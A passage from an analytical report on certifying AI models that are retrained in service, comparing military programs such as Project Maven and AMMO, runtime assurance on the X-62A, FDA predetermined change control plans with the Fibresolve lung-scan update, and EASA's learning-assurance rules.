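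DOT&E, which has the most discretion over those tests, has lost much of its staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reported findings on oversight staffing. An office of 46 people can't examine every retrained model in the armed forces. It can review test plans before programs begin, so the quality of those plans will largely determine what "appropriate" testing means.

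### The case for relying on the process

The volume of updates is a good reason to approve the retraining process rather than each model. If 100 units each retrain a detector every week, they produce 5,200 models a year. Giving each one a two-week field test would keep 200 test teams busy all year, and every detector would be out of date before its test ended. An official who insisted on personally approving each model would in practice stop most of the retraining.

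Delay also has a military cost. Suppose the enemy repaints its trucks, and the old detector now finds only 60 percent of them. A good new detector would find 90 percent and a bad one 40 percent. If 5 percent of new detectors are bad, fielding the new one at once would find on average

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 percent

of the trucks. On these numbers, a unit that waited two weeks for a field test would miss far more trucks than one that took the risk.

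Supporters of a process-based approach can also argue that the process improves with use. Whenever a detector fails in the field, engineers can add the footage to an automated regression test that every later model must pass. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining failures, and the unit can return to the previous version within minutes. These checks give each model some scrutiny without the delay of waiting for an official.

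But most of this supports automating per-model tests, which is also how continuous authorization works for software. There is usually an option between a two-week field test and no test. In the example, suppose an hour of automated testing catches nine in ten bad detectors and passes all the good ones, and the unit retrains whenever a detector fails. The average would rise to almost 90 percent with very little delay. The average also treats all errors alike, whether a detector misses a truck or mistakes a family's car for one. A detector that makes the second error more often may be unacceptable however many trucks it finds.

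Regression tests check behaviors that someone has thought of or that have already caused a failure, so they are weakest in the situations where underspecification matters most. Adding past failures to the tests helps, but an enemy who changes tactics is deliberately looking for cases the tests don't cover.

Monitoring can be too slow to identify a bad detector while it is still in use. Suppose good detectors miss 5 percent of trucks and a bad one misses 10 percent. The unit checks a detector's results on 200 trucks against reliable information and raises an alarm if it missed at least 16. This would give a false alarm for fewer than one good detector in 20 and catch the bad one about 85 percent of the time. If analysts can check 20 trucks a day, the test takes ten days, so a unit that retrains weekly would replace the bad detector before the test was finished.

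Even checking 20 trucks a day may be optimistic. Operators can see when a detector draws a box around a haystack, but to find a truck it missed, someone has to search the original video. Automatic monitors can compare new footage with the training data without any labels. This would reveal snow or a different camera, but not a poor detector produced by an unlucky seed, because the footage would look the same as before.

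Field records are more useful for judging the pipeline than for catching one bad model. Over a year, a unit could combine the results from all 52 detectors and estimate how often the pipeline's models miss trucks. If that rate rose, the authority would have a reason to withdraw the pipeline's approval. The people near this week's targets depend on this week's detector, so the check that matters to them is the one the unit runs before loading that detector onto the drones.

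## Military models retrained in service

Military teams have retrained models in service within days, sometimes within about a day, but much less is public about how they tested the new versions. Officials, contractors and auditors have described three American programs in some detail: Project Maven, which finds objects in drone video; Project AMMO, which finds mines in sonar and camera images; and a General Atomics system that recognizes objects at sea. Their accounts don't give a score that a retrained model had to reach or mention comparing repeated training runs of the same recipe. The teams may have set such scores and compared runs privately. Much of the work also predates the Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, which recommends that planners consider variation between runs.

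| Program | Time between versions | New training data | Published release check | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, first deployment | About a day | Drone video that analysts flagged | None | None reported |
| Maven, later contracts | 90 days to six months | Not published | Government inspection of each version, with no published pass mark | Rival companies' models |
| AMMO | Days | Sonar and camera images | None | None reported |
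| General Atomics | Weeks or days | Detections and errors recorded in flight | Choice of the best of several experiments | Different settings only |

### Project Maven's first updates

Maven's team trained its first models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then took them to a place that looked different in December 2017. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said a new location could have, for example, more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial and about 80 percent of the time just over a week in, after several updates.

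Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, explained the procedure at a conference in May 2018, according to C4ISRNET. If the model labeled a palm tree as a person, for example, the analyst pressed a button marked "train AI". The software saved the frames just before and after the mistake, people relabeled them, and the developer retrained the model and sent it back, all in about a day or less. Floyd said the team had retrained the model six times in five days at its first Africa Command site. Shanahan had spoken of six refinements in about eight days, perhaps at the same site. Neither officer mentioned a test between retraining and redeployment, though there may have been one.

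A gain of 20 points is far larger than the usual difference between seeds, so the updates probably did improve the model. But neither figure comes with a description of the test footage. If the team tested the model on scenes like those analysts had just corrected, the model would have done worse on the next day's video. The average could also hide negative flips, which are objects that an older version identified correctly and a newer one got wrong.

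Analysts notice false boxes more easily than missed objects, so retraining a model on their reports could make it draw fewer false boxes but miss more people.

Operators could also change which detections they saw. Floyd described a slider that set the minimum confidence for showing a detection. Some operators might choose 80 percent, while others might choose 20 percent to see objects they would otherwise overlook. A retrained model may be more or less confident about the same truck, so the number of missed trucks can change even when the slider setting stays the same. A test of a new version therefore has to cover the settings that operators use.

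### Inspections and accreditation

Maven's later contracts had more formal checks. The Pentagon's inspector general examined them from October 2020 to October 2021. The resulting *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the project team regularly inspected the models' performance at each round of testing and fielding, and reviewed test reports and modeling results. The contracts' quality plans set acceptable levels of performance, but the public version of the evaluation, which is partly redacted, does not include them. Work proceeded in 90-day periods, and at least one contract produced an improved model every six months.

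The inspector general's main criticism was that the team's measures and procedures were provisional and not formally written down. An authority could hardly certify such a pipeline, because a change of staff could alter its release checks unnoticed. The team later supplied a standard operating procedure, and the inspector general closed the related recommendation. A Pentagon acquisition official suggested agreeing on new test criteria at the start of each period. Testers could then add snow or striped trucks as conditions changed, but would still set the criteria before anyone saw the results.

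*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to choose and strike targets. The corps tied each 90-day development period to a military exercise, sometimes with live fire, and a contractor, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing. At times several companies built vision models for the same task. Comparing their models helps a buyer choose between pipelines, but it can't show how much one company's next model will differ from its last.

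Soldiers caught some failures themselves. They noticed that a model performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also reports that operators switched models off when they saw accuracy fall. This is a useful last defense, but it works only when soldiers can see the errors.

The closest official practice to pipeline certification is accreditation by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which now runs much of Maven. In 2024 the agency began a trial of accreditation for models that analyze imagery. NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". But SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a later campaign in which companies put models through a 90-day process to get the models themselves accredited.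 Neither source explains whether a retrained version keeps the accreditation. If it does not, a supplier on Maven's 90-day cycle would have a new model ready by the time NGA accredited the old one.

### Project AMMO and the speed of updates

AMMO retrains the models that underwater drones use to recognize mines. Seabeds differ as much as landscapes do. A Pentagon official quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers, contrasts the bottom of the Red Sea with the waters off Hawaii. At an exercise in fall 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an update takes a few days instead of six months, 97 percent less time.

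Later figures come mostly from Domino, which supplies the project's main software platform. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) claims that retraining a model now takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and that getting it onto a drone takes 6 days instead of 6 months. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports a new contract worth up to $99.7 million, awarded while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week.

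All these figures measure speed. The suppliers and officials specify no detection rate, no limit on false alarms and no test that a new model must pass before a drone carries it. Domino mentions "strict accreditation and classification requirements", but these may concern network security and secrecy more than the ability to find mines. Stone reports that the platform lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and send out corrections, but monitoring is least able to detect the worst error, a missed mine.

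A week may be long enough to retrain a model but too short to test it. The zero-failure formula requires a test on 59 mines with no misses to show with 95 percent confidence that a model finds at least 95 percent of mines of a new type. The mines should lie in different places and conditions, because 59 sonar passes over one mine are not 59 independent tests. A model retrained for Iranian mines also needs a test on Russian mines, in case retraining has made it worse at finding them.

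### The General Atomics pipeline

In *Rapid Retraining Architecture for Deploying AI/ML at the Speed of Relevance*, Chen, Dorn and colleagues (2023) describe how their employer, General Atomics, retrains a model that marks objects at sea for an aircraft's operator. The aircraft's system records detections and mistakes, people label them, and developers train several versions with different settings or subsets of the data. They choose the best and place it in a registry with a record of its data and settings. After deployment, software compares the model's performance with the developers' results and reports any shortfall.

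The engineers say this automation cut the time to run the pipeline by 75 percent. The figure covers only the time a person spends clicking, typing and remembering the next step, which they estimated at 222.3 seconds for the manual process and 54.0 seconds for the automated one. It excludes labeling, the hours a computer needs for training and testing, and the time people take to decide which model to release. The estimated saving is therefore less than three minutes of a developer's work per release, and the estimate does not measure whether testing became faster or better.

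Accuracy rose by about 10.6 percent between October 2022 and May 2023, while the training data grew by about 11 percent. Chen and colleagues argue that the team could not have used the new data in time without automation, which is plausible. But they did not run the old process on the same data, so the gain could have come from the data, the search for better settings, or both. They report only the relative increase, without the starting accuracy or the composition of the test set.

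They also don't describe a minimum score for release. Choosing the best of several versions is a weaker check, because one version will always be best, even if all of them miss ships in fog. The versions differed in their settings, so their scores don't measure how much a new seed alone would change the model.

The pipeline would make that measurement easy. Setting up five experiments by hand takes a person about 11 minutes, according to the engineers' formula. In the automated system, each extra experiment takes only a few more lines in an input file. A developer could type a request for ten runs of the chosen recipe, each with a different seed, in about a minute, and the system would then run them automatically. The system already stores more than 40 measures and settings for each run, compared with 15 under the manual process, so it would hold most of the records needed for a pipeline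 certificate.

### A proposal to certify a system that retrains itself

Engineers at a Navy aviation center in Lakehurst, New Jersey, have proposed something closer to pipeline certification. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes a vision system that would track aircraft on a carrier's deck, detect changes in its surroundings and retrain itself. The certificate would cover the whole system, including the parts that determine when a new model may enter service.

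An image goes to several small classifiers, each trained on different data. Each returns an answer with a set of trust scores, such as how closely the image resembles its training images and how far its first choice leads its second. A manager, also a trained network, weighs the answers. If it rates none of the classifiers as reliable enough, it requests retraining. A separate detector compresses and reconstructs each image. It learned to do this on the original data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike that data.

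A runtime monitor checks the trust scores against the system's requirements. It also runs the classifiers on a stored test set to find out whether they have forgotten earlier tasks. Depending on the problem, it can warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down.

Each classifier keeps a reserved set of weights alongside an active set that goes on learning. The new weights replace the reserved ones only under three conditions:

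1. A human supervisor approves, unless someone has switched that requirement off.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The current weights fail those standards, or the new ones are better and the system is set to maximize performance.

The second condition is that the pipeline tests each model. The third condition can reduce churn, because a system that is not set to maximize performance does not replace an adequate model.

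The last two parts are a predictor and a certifier. The predictor uses a model of the environment, trained on the original data, to generate images that the system is likely to encounter in the future. The certifier runs the whole system on these images and estimates when it will violate its requirements and how likely that is. The estimate could determine the date of the next inspection, much as a fixed service life determines when an aircraft part is replaced.

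### What the digit experiment showed

Goodman and colleagues tested some of these parts on small images of handwritten digits, which they rotated to imitate changing conditions. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees classified every test image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 percent at 90 to 120 degrees. The separate detector's reconstruction error rose as the digits were rotated further from its training images, so the detector could recognize unfamiliar data without labels.

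The retraining results were mixed. In one set of trials, the system barely did better than one that never retrained. In another, a version that replaced its data quickly stayed accurate well beyond its original range, while the monitor flagged both the version that replaced its data more slowly and the one that never retrained. The engineers conclude that the system can keep up with slow changes but not fast ones. This is hard to judge because they describe the data as moving 10 degrees per step in the "fast" trials and 5 to 20 in the "slow" ones. They ran each trial three times and reported averages, which don't show how much the retrained systems differed from one another.

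The experiment did not test the predictor or the certifier, which were left for later work. It therefore supports the monitoring and, in favorable conditions, the retraining, but provides no guarantee about future models. Any such guarantee would depend on three assumptions.

The stored tests must cover the behavior that matters, as in any per-model testing.

The monitor works only if the trust scores track accuracy. It can't measure accuracy on live images, because nobody has labeled them, so it relies on a correlation observed in the experiment. A classifier that is confidently wrong could go undetected. Its errors could also make it worse, since the system adds confidently labeled images to its training data.

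Finally, the generated images must resemble the real future. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the generator and the real world give to any event. Then

real chance of failure ≤ predicted chance of failure + ε

If the certifier predicts a 1 percent chance of failure and ε is 10 percent, the true chance could be as high as 11 percent. ε might be small on a carrier's deck, where the same types of aircraft move over the same surface. But nobody can put a limit on ε for a battlefield, because a model of the environment trained on last year's footage can't be expected to generate trucks painted with zebra stripes.

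### Limits that hold for any model

Some requirements don't need a prediction of how the model will behave. In runtime assurance, a separate and simpler system watches the model and takes over before it breaks a fixed limit. The usual design has a monitor and a backup controller. Let S be the set of safe states, for instance every position and speed that keeps an aircraft above a minimum altitude and inside a test range. Let C be the smaller set of states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft in S indefinitely. Many times a second,

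1. the learned pilot proposes a movement of the controls,
2. the monitor calculates where that would take the aircraft before the next check,
3. if the aircraft would stay in C, it carries out the movement,
4. if not, the backup controller flies the aircraft instead.

An aircraft that starts in C therefore stays in C, whatever commands the learned pilot outputs. The argument does not depend on the pilot's weights, so it also applies to the next retrained version.

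The limits come from ordinary mechanics. Suppose an aircraft is descending at speed v, the backup takes a time t to respond, and it then pulls up with acceleration a. Before leveling out, the aircraft loses

height = vt + v²/2a

An aircraft descending at 100 meters per second, with a one-second delay and an upward acceleration of 20 meters per second squared, loses 100 + 250 = 350 meters of altitude before it stops descending. To protect a floor of 1,500 meters, the backup must take over at or above 1,850 meters. A similar calculation gives the distance an aircraft needs to turn away from a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. At 200 meters per second in a level turn with a 60-degree bank, the aircraft needs about 2.4 kilometers.

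The best-known flight tests of learned pilots used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies to try out new control software. When the aircraft exceeds preset limits, a safety system disconnects the experimental software and returns control to a safety pilot on board, who can also switch the software off. With these protections, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights in 2022 and 2023. The learned pilots flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots did not have to switch them off during those fights. Without such protections, engineers would have needed far more evidence for each change to the learned pilot before takeoff.

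For certification, this divides the requirement R into two parts. The first part, which covers altitude, speed and location, holds for every model the pipeline can produce, as long as the sensors, the monitor and the backup work and the calculations describe the aircraft correctly. Engineers can test those components once and keep them unchanged while the learned pilot changes. The second part covers how well the pilot does its job, which still varies from model to model. A badly retrained pilot could stay safe but lose every dogfight, or approach the limits so often that the backup does most of the flying. Engineers could easily compare versions by the number of backup takeovers per hour, which can be counted without labels.

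Runtime assurance can't do the same for a decision about a target. An altimeter measures height independently of the learned pilot, but no instrument measures whether a truck is military. A second vision model could check the first, but if it learned from similar footage it may make the same mistake. The monitor in the Navy proposal has this difficulty because its trust scores measure how familiar an image looks, not whether the answer is right.

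A simple system can limit the harm from a wrong decision. It can stop a weapon from firing outside an approved area or time, cap the number of shots, or require a person's approval for each shot. These limits do not make a retrained detector any less likely to mistake a family's car for a military truck.

In mine hunting, there may be no safe action to fall back on. A monitor can keep an underwater drone off the seabed and inside its search area. But if the retrained model misses a mine, nothing triggers the monitor to take over, and a ship may follow the drone through a channel that the ship's crew believes is clear.

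## Medical devices approved with a plan for retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets some companies retrain medical AI without asking permission for each new version. The company first submits a predetermined change control plan, which states what it may change, how it will retrain the model and which tests the new version must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company tests each retrained model itself and releases those that pass. In the terms used earlier, the FDA approves the pipeline A and the requirement R in advance, and the company must show that each new model h meets R.

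### Section 515C and the FDA's guidance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, removes this requirement for changes that follow an approved plan and keep the device within its intended use. FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar that the section covers all types of device, not only those that use AI.

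The current advice for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). National Law Review dates it to August 18, 2025, and the version it replaced to December 4, 2024. Both versions divide a plan into the same three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail:

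- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

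The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its approved plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

### What the manufacturer does before each release

Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer with an approved plan goes through roughly these steps each time it retrains:

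1. It checks that the plan lists the change.
2. It collects and labels data as the plan describes, and keeps the test data away from the developers.
3. It retrains only the parts of the model that the plan allows.
4. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version, and checks the results against the pass marks.
5. If the new version passes, it records the change, updates the labeling, tells users what is different and monitors the device in use.

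Comparing the new version with the original, and not only with the latest one, keeps small declines from adding up over many updates.

If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. It may repeat the test only if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted test file. The 2024 guidance doesn't address whether the manufacturer may instead train another model with a new seed and test it. If this is allowed, a weak pipeline could eventually produce a passing model by luck.

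The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan is. In one, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the company has to use a different method to establish the correct answers, so it needs a new authorization. In another, a company retrains a patient monitor to detect dangerous instability more reliably and finds that the new model can also predict it. The company can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan included no tests for it.

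### One update to a lung-scan device

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria of Berkeley, California, checks CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. The software's result is either suggestive of the disease or inconclusive, and specialists consider it along with other evidence.

The FDA authorized the device in 2024, and its database lists a version with a change plan as cleared on November 7, 2025. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model design, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests (FDA, 2025). Each new version must perform at least about as well as the one before, but the FDA's public summary gives no numerical threshold.

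Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), who include Imvaria's chief executive, report the numbers in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a study of the first update. They write that the plan was part of the original authorization, but the FDA's clearance letter and summary describe it as a later addition.

Version 2 combines the original network with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The team trained the second network on the same group of patients as the first, so this was a change of recipe, not a refresh of the data. Version 2 had to pass a non-inferiority test on two measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. For each measure, the requirement was

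lower confidence limit of (new score − old score) > −10 points

The protocol also required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, and the team tested whether its sensitivity was above 30 percent and its specificity above 80 percent. The team compared the two versions on the same 300 patients that Imvaria had used to get the original device authorized.

| Test patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
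|---|---|---|
| All scans: patients with the disease, flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All scans: other patients, not flagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Scans of the approved thickness: patients with the disease, flagged | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Scans of the approved thickness: other patients, not flagged | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

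Version 2 passed. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant.

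Churn of 3.3 percent is very low for a new version, but version 2 contains all of version 1. It also uses version 1 alone when a patient's lung capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. The result is therefore poor evidence of how much a model retrained from scratch would differ.

### How demanding the test was

A 10-point margin is wide for a device that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. Suppose a new version changes the result for 6 percent of patients with the disease and its true sensitivity is 5 points lower. In a test with 83 such patients, it would still pass the non-inferiority test more than half the time, although it might miss the separate 30 percent target.

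The same test is more likely to fail a good model if its results differ a lot from its predecessor's. A new version that is exactly as sensitive as the old one passes about 98 percent of the time if it changes 6 percent of the results, but only about two-thirds of the time if it changes 20 percent. More changed results make the measured difference less certain, which lowers the confidence limit. The test therefore favors low churn, although the plan sets no limit on it.

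The reported non-inferiority result covers all 300 patients, but 163 of their scans had slices thicker than the 3 millimeters the FDA authorized for the device. Both of version 2's new errors were among the 137 scans of the authorized thickness. Only 40 of those 137 scans came from patients with the disease, too few for a precise comparison.

The change plan also holds new versions to the same statistical standards as the original device, although the FDA had criticized those standards. *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA's summary of its original review, reports that the agency disagreed with the study's main targets. Imvaria had compared the device's specificity with a fixed 80 percent, but its sensitivity with that of an expert panel applying a strict definition of the disease. The FDA considered this statistically unsound because both comparisons favored the device.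 It authorized Fibresolve anyway, citing a "small probable benefit" and the difficulty of diagnosing the disease.

The test scans date from 2005 to 2018. FDA reviewers warned that the results might not apply to newer scanners and that doctors had changed how they diagnose the disease. They required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after its release. Testing version 2 on the old scans can show that it is about as good as version 1 on those patients, but not how well either version works on newer scanners.

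### Seeds, repeated training and reused tests

The 2024 guidance doesn't mention random seeds or ask manufacturers to train a model more than once. It mentions cross-validation and ensembles only as ways to reduce bias. These omissions matter less than they would in a certificate that replaced per-model testing, because the release test can still catch a bad model if it covers the right behavior.

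Such a failure could go unnoticed in one of the FDA's examples. A company wants to extend a skin-lesion device to new smartphones and tests it on two of them. If the company later retrains the model, those results may not hold, since Google's identically trained retinal models differed more from one another on an unfamiliar type of camera. The FDA recommends plans for testing the entire device after each change, which should include every approved phone. A company that tested only the newest phone could miss a decline in performance on the others.

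Manufacturers could measure this variation when they apply for a plan. They could train ten models with the proposed recipe and report the spread in results for each camera and patient group, which would help the FDA judge whether the pass marks leave enough margin.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers that plan to use a test set repeatedly to explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. The agency sets no limit on the number of uses and doesn't require new patients for each update.

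Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues defend reuse as far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision, and testing two versions on the same patients does remove much of the noise from the comparison. But when a company tests many candidates this way, the best one can look like an improvement by luck. Suppose it tests ten that are all exactly as good as the current version, and each changes 6 percent of results for patients with the disease. With 83 such patients, the best candidate would typically appear about 4 percentage points more sensitive than the current version, slightly more than the 3.6 points that version 2 gained. This probably did not happen with Fibresolve, since the team describes only one modification, but a company that retrained every month would have to guard against it.

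### The attempt to approve developers

In 2017, before Congress authorized change plans, the FDA began its Software Precertification Pilot Program, known as Pre-Cert, with nine companies. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances*, the program aimed to certify companies and their internal processes rather than individual devices. A company that demonstrated what the FDA called organizational excellence would get a faster review of its software, or in some cases no review. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains that the FDA would then use data on each product's real-world performance to verify that it remained safe and effective.

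The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with a report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new system of regulation, but that Congress would have to create one. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* says the FDA conceded it lacked the legal authority to run the program as it had envisioned. One expert had warned the agency about this early on.

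The pilot ended because of a legal obstacle, so its end is little evidence about whether companies with a good quality culture make better devices. Three months later, Congress passed section 515C, which gave the FDA a narrower power to approve specific changes to a specific device.

Under the new law, the FDA must reject a plan for a device in the strictest review category if the manufacturer's methods or controls break the agency's quality rules. But a good quality system doesn't excuse a company from testing a retrained model.

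### How plans have worked so far

*AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for monitoring medical AI, counts more than 1,500 machine learning devices authorized by June 2026 and reports that companies still generally lock their models after authorization. It also points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A locked model can therefore get worse without anyone noticing.

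Much of the research published on plans in 2025 and 2026 analyzes the rules rather than the results of updates, so the Fibresolve study is unusually useful despite its weaknesses. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) warns that similar plans proposed for medical devices in the European Union would cover only changes a company can foresee when it applies, and that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee theirs. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls the FDA's plan the most developed model from outside the EU. The EU's AI Act already lets a company make changes it has defined in advance without a new assessment, but doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

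### Patients and adversaries

A military could copy much of this arrangement. An authority could approve a plan that lets a unit add new footage from the same cameras, lists the vehicles the detector must find, and sets minimum scores for detection in snow and for trucks under trees. The unit would test each new detector against the previous version and the original, and keep the previous version if the new one failed. This would add the performance tests that the Pentagon's continuous authorization lacks.

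The necessary changes would be much harder to foresee for a military system. Scanners and medical guidelines change over the years, but nobody changes how diseased lungs look to defeat the software. An enemy that paints zebra stripes on its trucks is trying to create a case the plan doesn't cover. In the skin-lesion example, the FDA would require a new submission for a switch to thermal cameras, because the company's plan didn't include them. A drone unit may need to make the same switch within days.

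Medicine also has better ways to find out whether a model was right. Doctors had examined surgical tissue from 94.7 percent of the Fibresolve test patients, and specialists had agreed on a final diagnosis for each one. Even so, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A military unit that retrains its detector every week would replace it about 30 times in that period, and the unit may never learn what was inside a truck it destroyed.

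Pass marks are less reliable for rare events. With 83 diseased patients, the 95 percent range for Fibresolve's sensitivity was about 10 points either way. If a new enemy vehicle appears in only ten independent scenes, the range for a detector that finds about half of them is roughly 30 points either way, which is too wide to test a 10-point non-inferiority margin for that vehicle. The authority could require more footage before release, stage scenes with captured or replica vehicles, or forbid using the detector to select that type of target until a larger test is possible.

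## European aviation's rules for the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft, wants evidence from developers about how they trained a model as well as the model itself. In its guidance, EASA asks whether training gives consistent results when repeated, which neither the FDA nor the Pentagon firmly requires. But EASA lets the developer decide how consistent is good enough, and a retrained model still has to go through most of the checks again.

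### Why aviation examines how developers write software

Testing alone can't show that flight software is safe enough. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is less than one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours by the zero-failure formula, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Authorities therefore also examine how developers wrote the software. The main standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from Level A, where a fault could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

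Under DO-178C, developers break down what the software must do into detailed requirements and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. If a programmer changes a line, the team can use these links to find the affected requirements and tests, and can often repeat only those tests. This makes a small update much easier to approve than a new program, although following the standard doesn't get a team's future software approved in advance.

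A trained model breaks these links. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned aviation standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE point out that people can't directly understand a model's design or trace its details to the functions it should perform. For example, no particular weights in a vehicle detector correspond to "find trucks in snow", so after retraining, the team can't tell which tests it could safely skip.

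### Learning assurance

EASA's approach, called learning assurance, consists of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the model meets its requirements and works on new data. It grew out of a project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process as an important result of their first report, in 2020.

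Conventional development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers refine the requirements level by level until they can write code, then test the code against each level in reverse order. The W-shaped process adds another V for learning. Developers collect data, train a model and verify it. They then convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

EASA sets out the details in a concept paper of March 2024. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will work, such as ranges of altitude, brightness and weather, and show that their data covers them. One method divides these conditions into boxes and counts the examples in each. Five conditions with ten ranges each make 100,000 boxes, so many will probably be empty. EASA asks for the trained model's results on every pair of conditions, which in this example is only 1,000 combinations. A detector that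 fails only when snow, dusk and a new camera occur together could pass, because the results cover two conditions at a time.

EASA also acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image. A dataset could cover every listed range and still contain no truck with zebra stripes.

Like MIT Lincoln Laboratory, EASA warns that developers may need a new test set after a poor result leads them to change the data or the training settings. A unit that retrains often might not have enough newly labeled footage to follow this rule every time.

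After training, developers freeze the weights and convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. They must check that the conversion hasn't damaged the model's performance and assess any differences between the training and onboard hardware. EASA warns that existing guidance doesn't cover some features of graphics processors, including processing that can vary from run to run.

### What developers must show about repeated training

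Three of EASA's objectives bear on how much retrained models differ. One asks developers to consider bias and variance when they choose a type of model, and to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. For squared error, the average error over many training runs is

average error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error of the pipeline's average prediction, variance is the spread of individual models around that average, and noise is the variation in the data that no model can predict. EASA suggests estimating bias and variance by training on different subsets of the data. It expects simpler models to vary less, but the experiments with neural networks don't consistently support this. BERT-large varied more than BERT-base in Jordan's fine-tuning runs, while larger medical image classifiers generally disagreed less than smaller ones.

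Another objective asks whether the chosen model's bias and variance are acceptable. EASA suggests measuring variance as the statistical variance of the error on the training data. If developers calculate it across several training runs, it measures how much the runs differ on the training images. Variance calculated across the images for one model doesn't measure this. A classifier that is wrong on 5 percent of images has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, whether the next run would agree with it on every image or on far fewer.

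The EASA objective most relevant to retraining requires developers to analyze the stability of the learning algorithm. They should examine how the trained model changes when they replace training examples, add noise or introduce labeling errors. Considering other sources of variation, such as the random starting weights, is optional. EASA separately requires stability tests of the finished model, which check whether a small change in the input, such as sensor noise, changes the output. A detector could pass those tests even if the next training run would produce a very different detector.

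Developers choose the measure of stability and the acceptable level, and these choices can decide whether a pipeline counts as stable. Summers and Dinneen's pipeline could be called stable if the developer measured average accuracy, but not if the developer measured individual answers, because its models disagreed on about a tenth of the images. An authority that cares about individual targets should therefore specify churn, the share of inputs on which retrained models disagree, as the measure.

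### A bound on the error in use

EASA also asks for a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may do in use than in development. Let E_in be the model's error on its n training examples and E_out its expected error on new examples from the same distribution. The bound has the form

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random choice of training data, ε is the largest gap the developer will accept, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. One version in EASA's paper, based on work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis from 1971, is

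ε = √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

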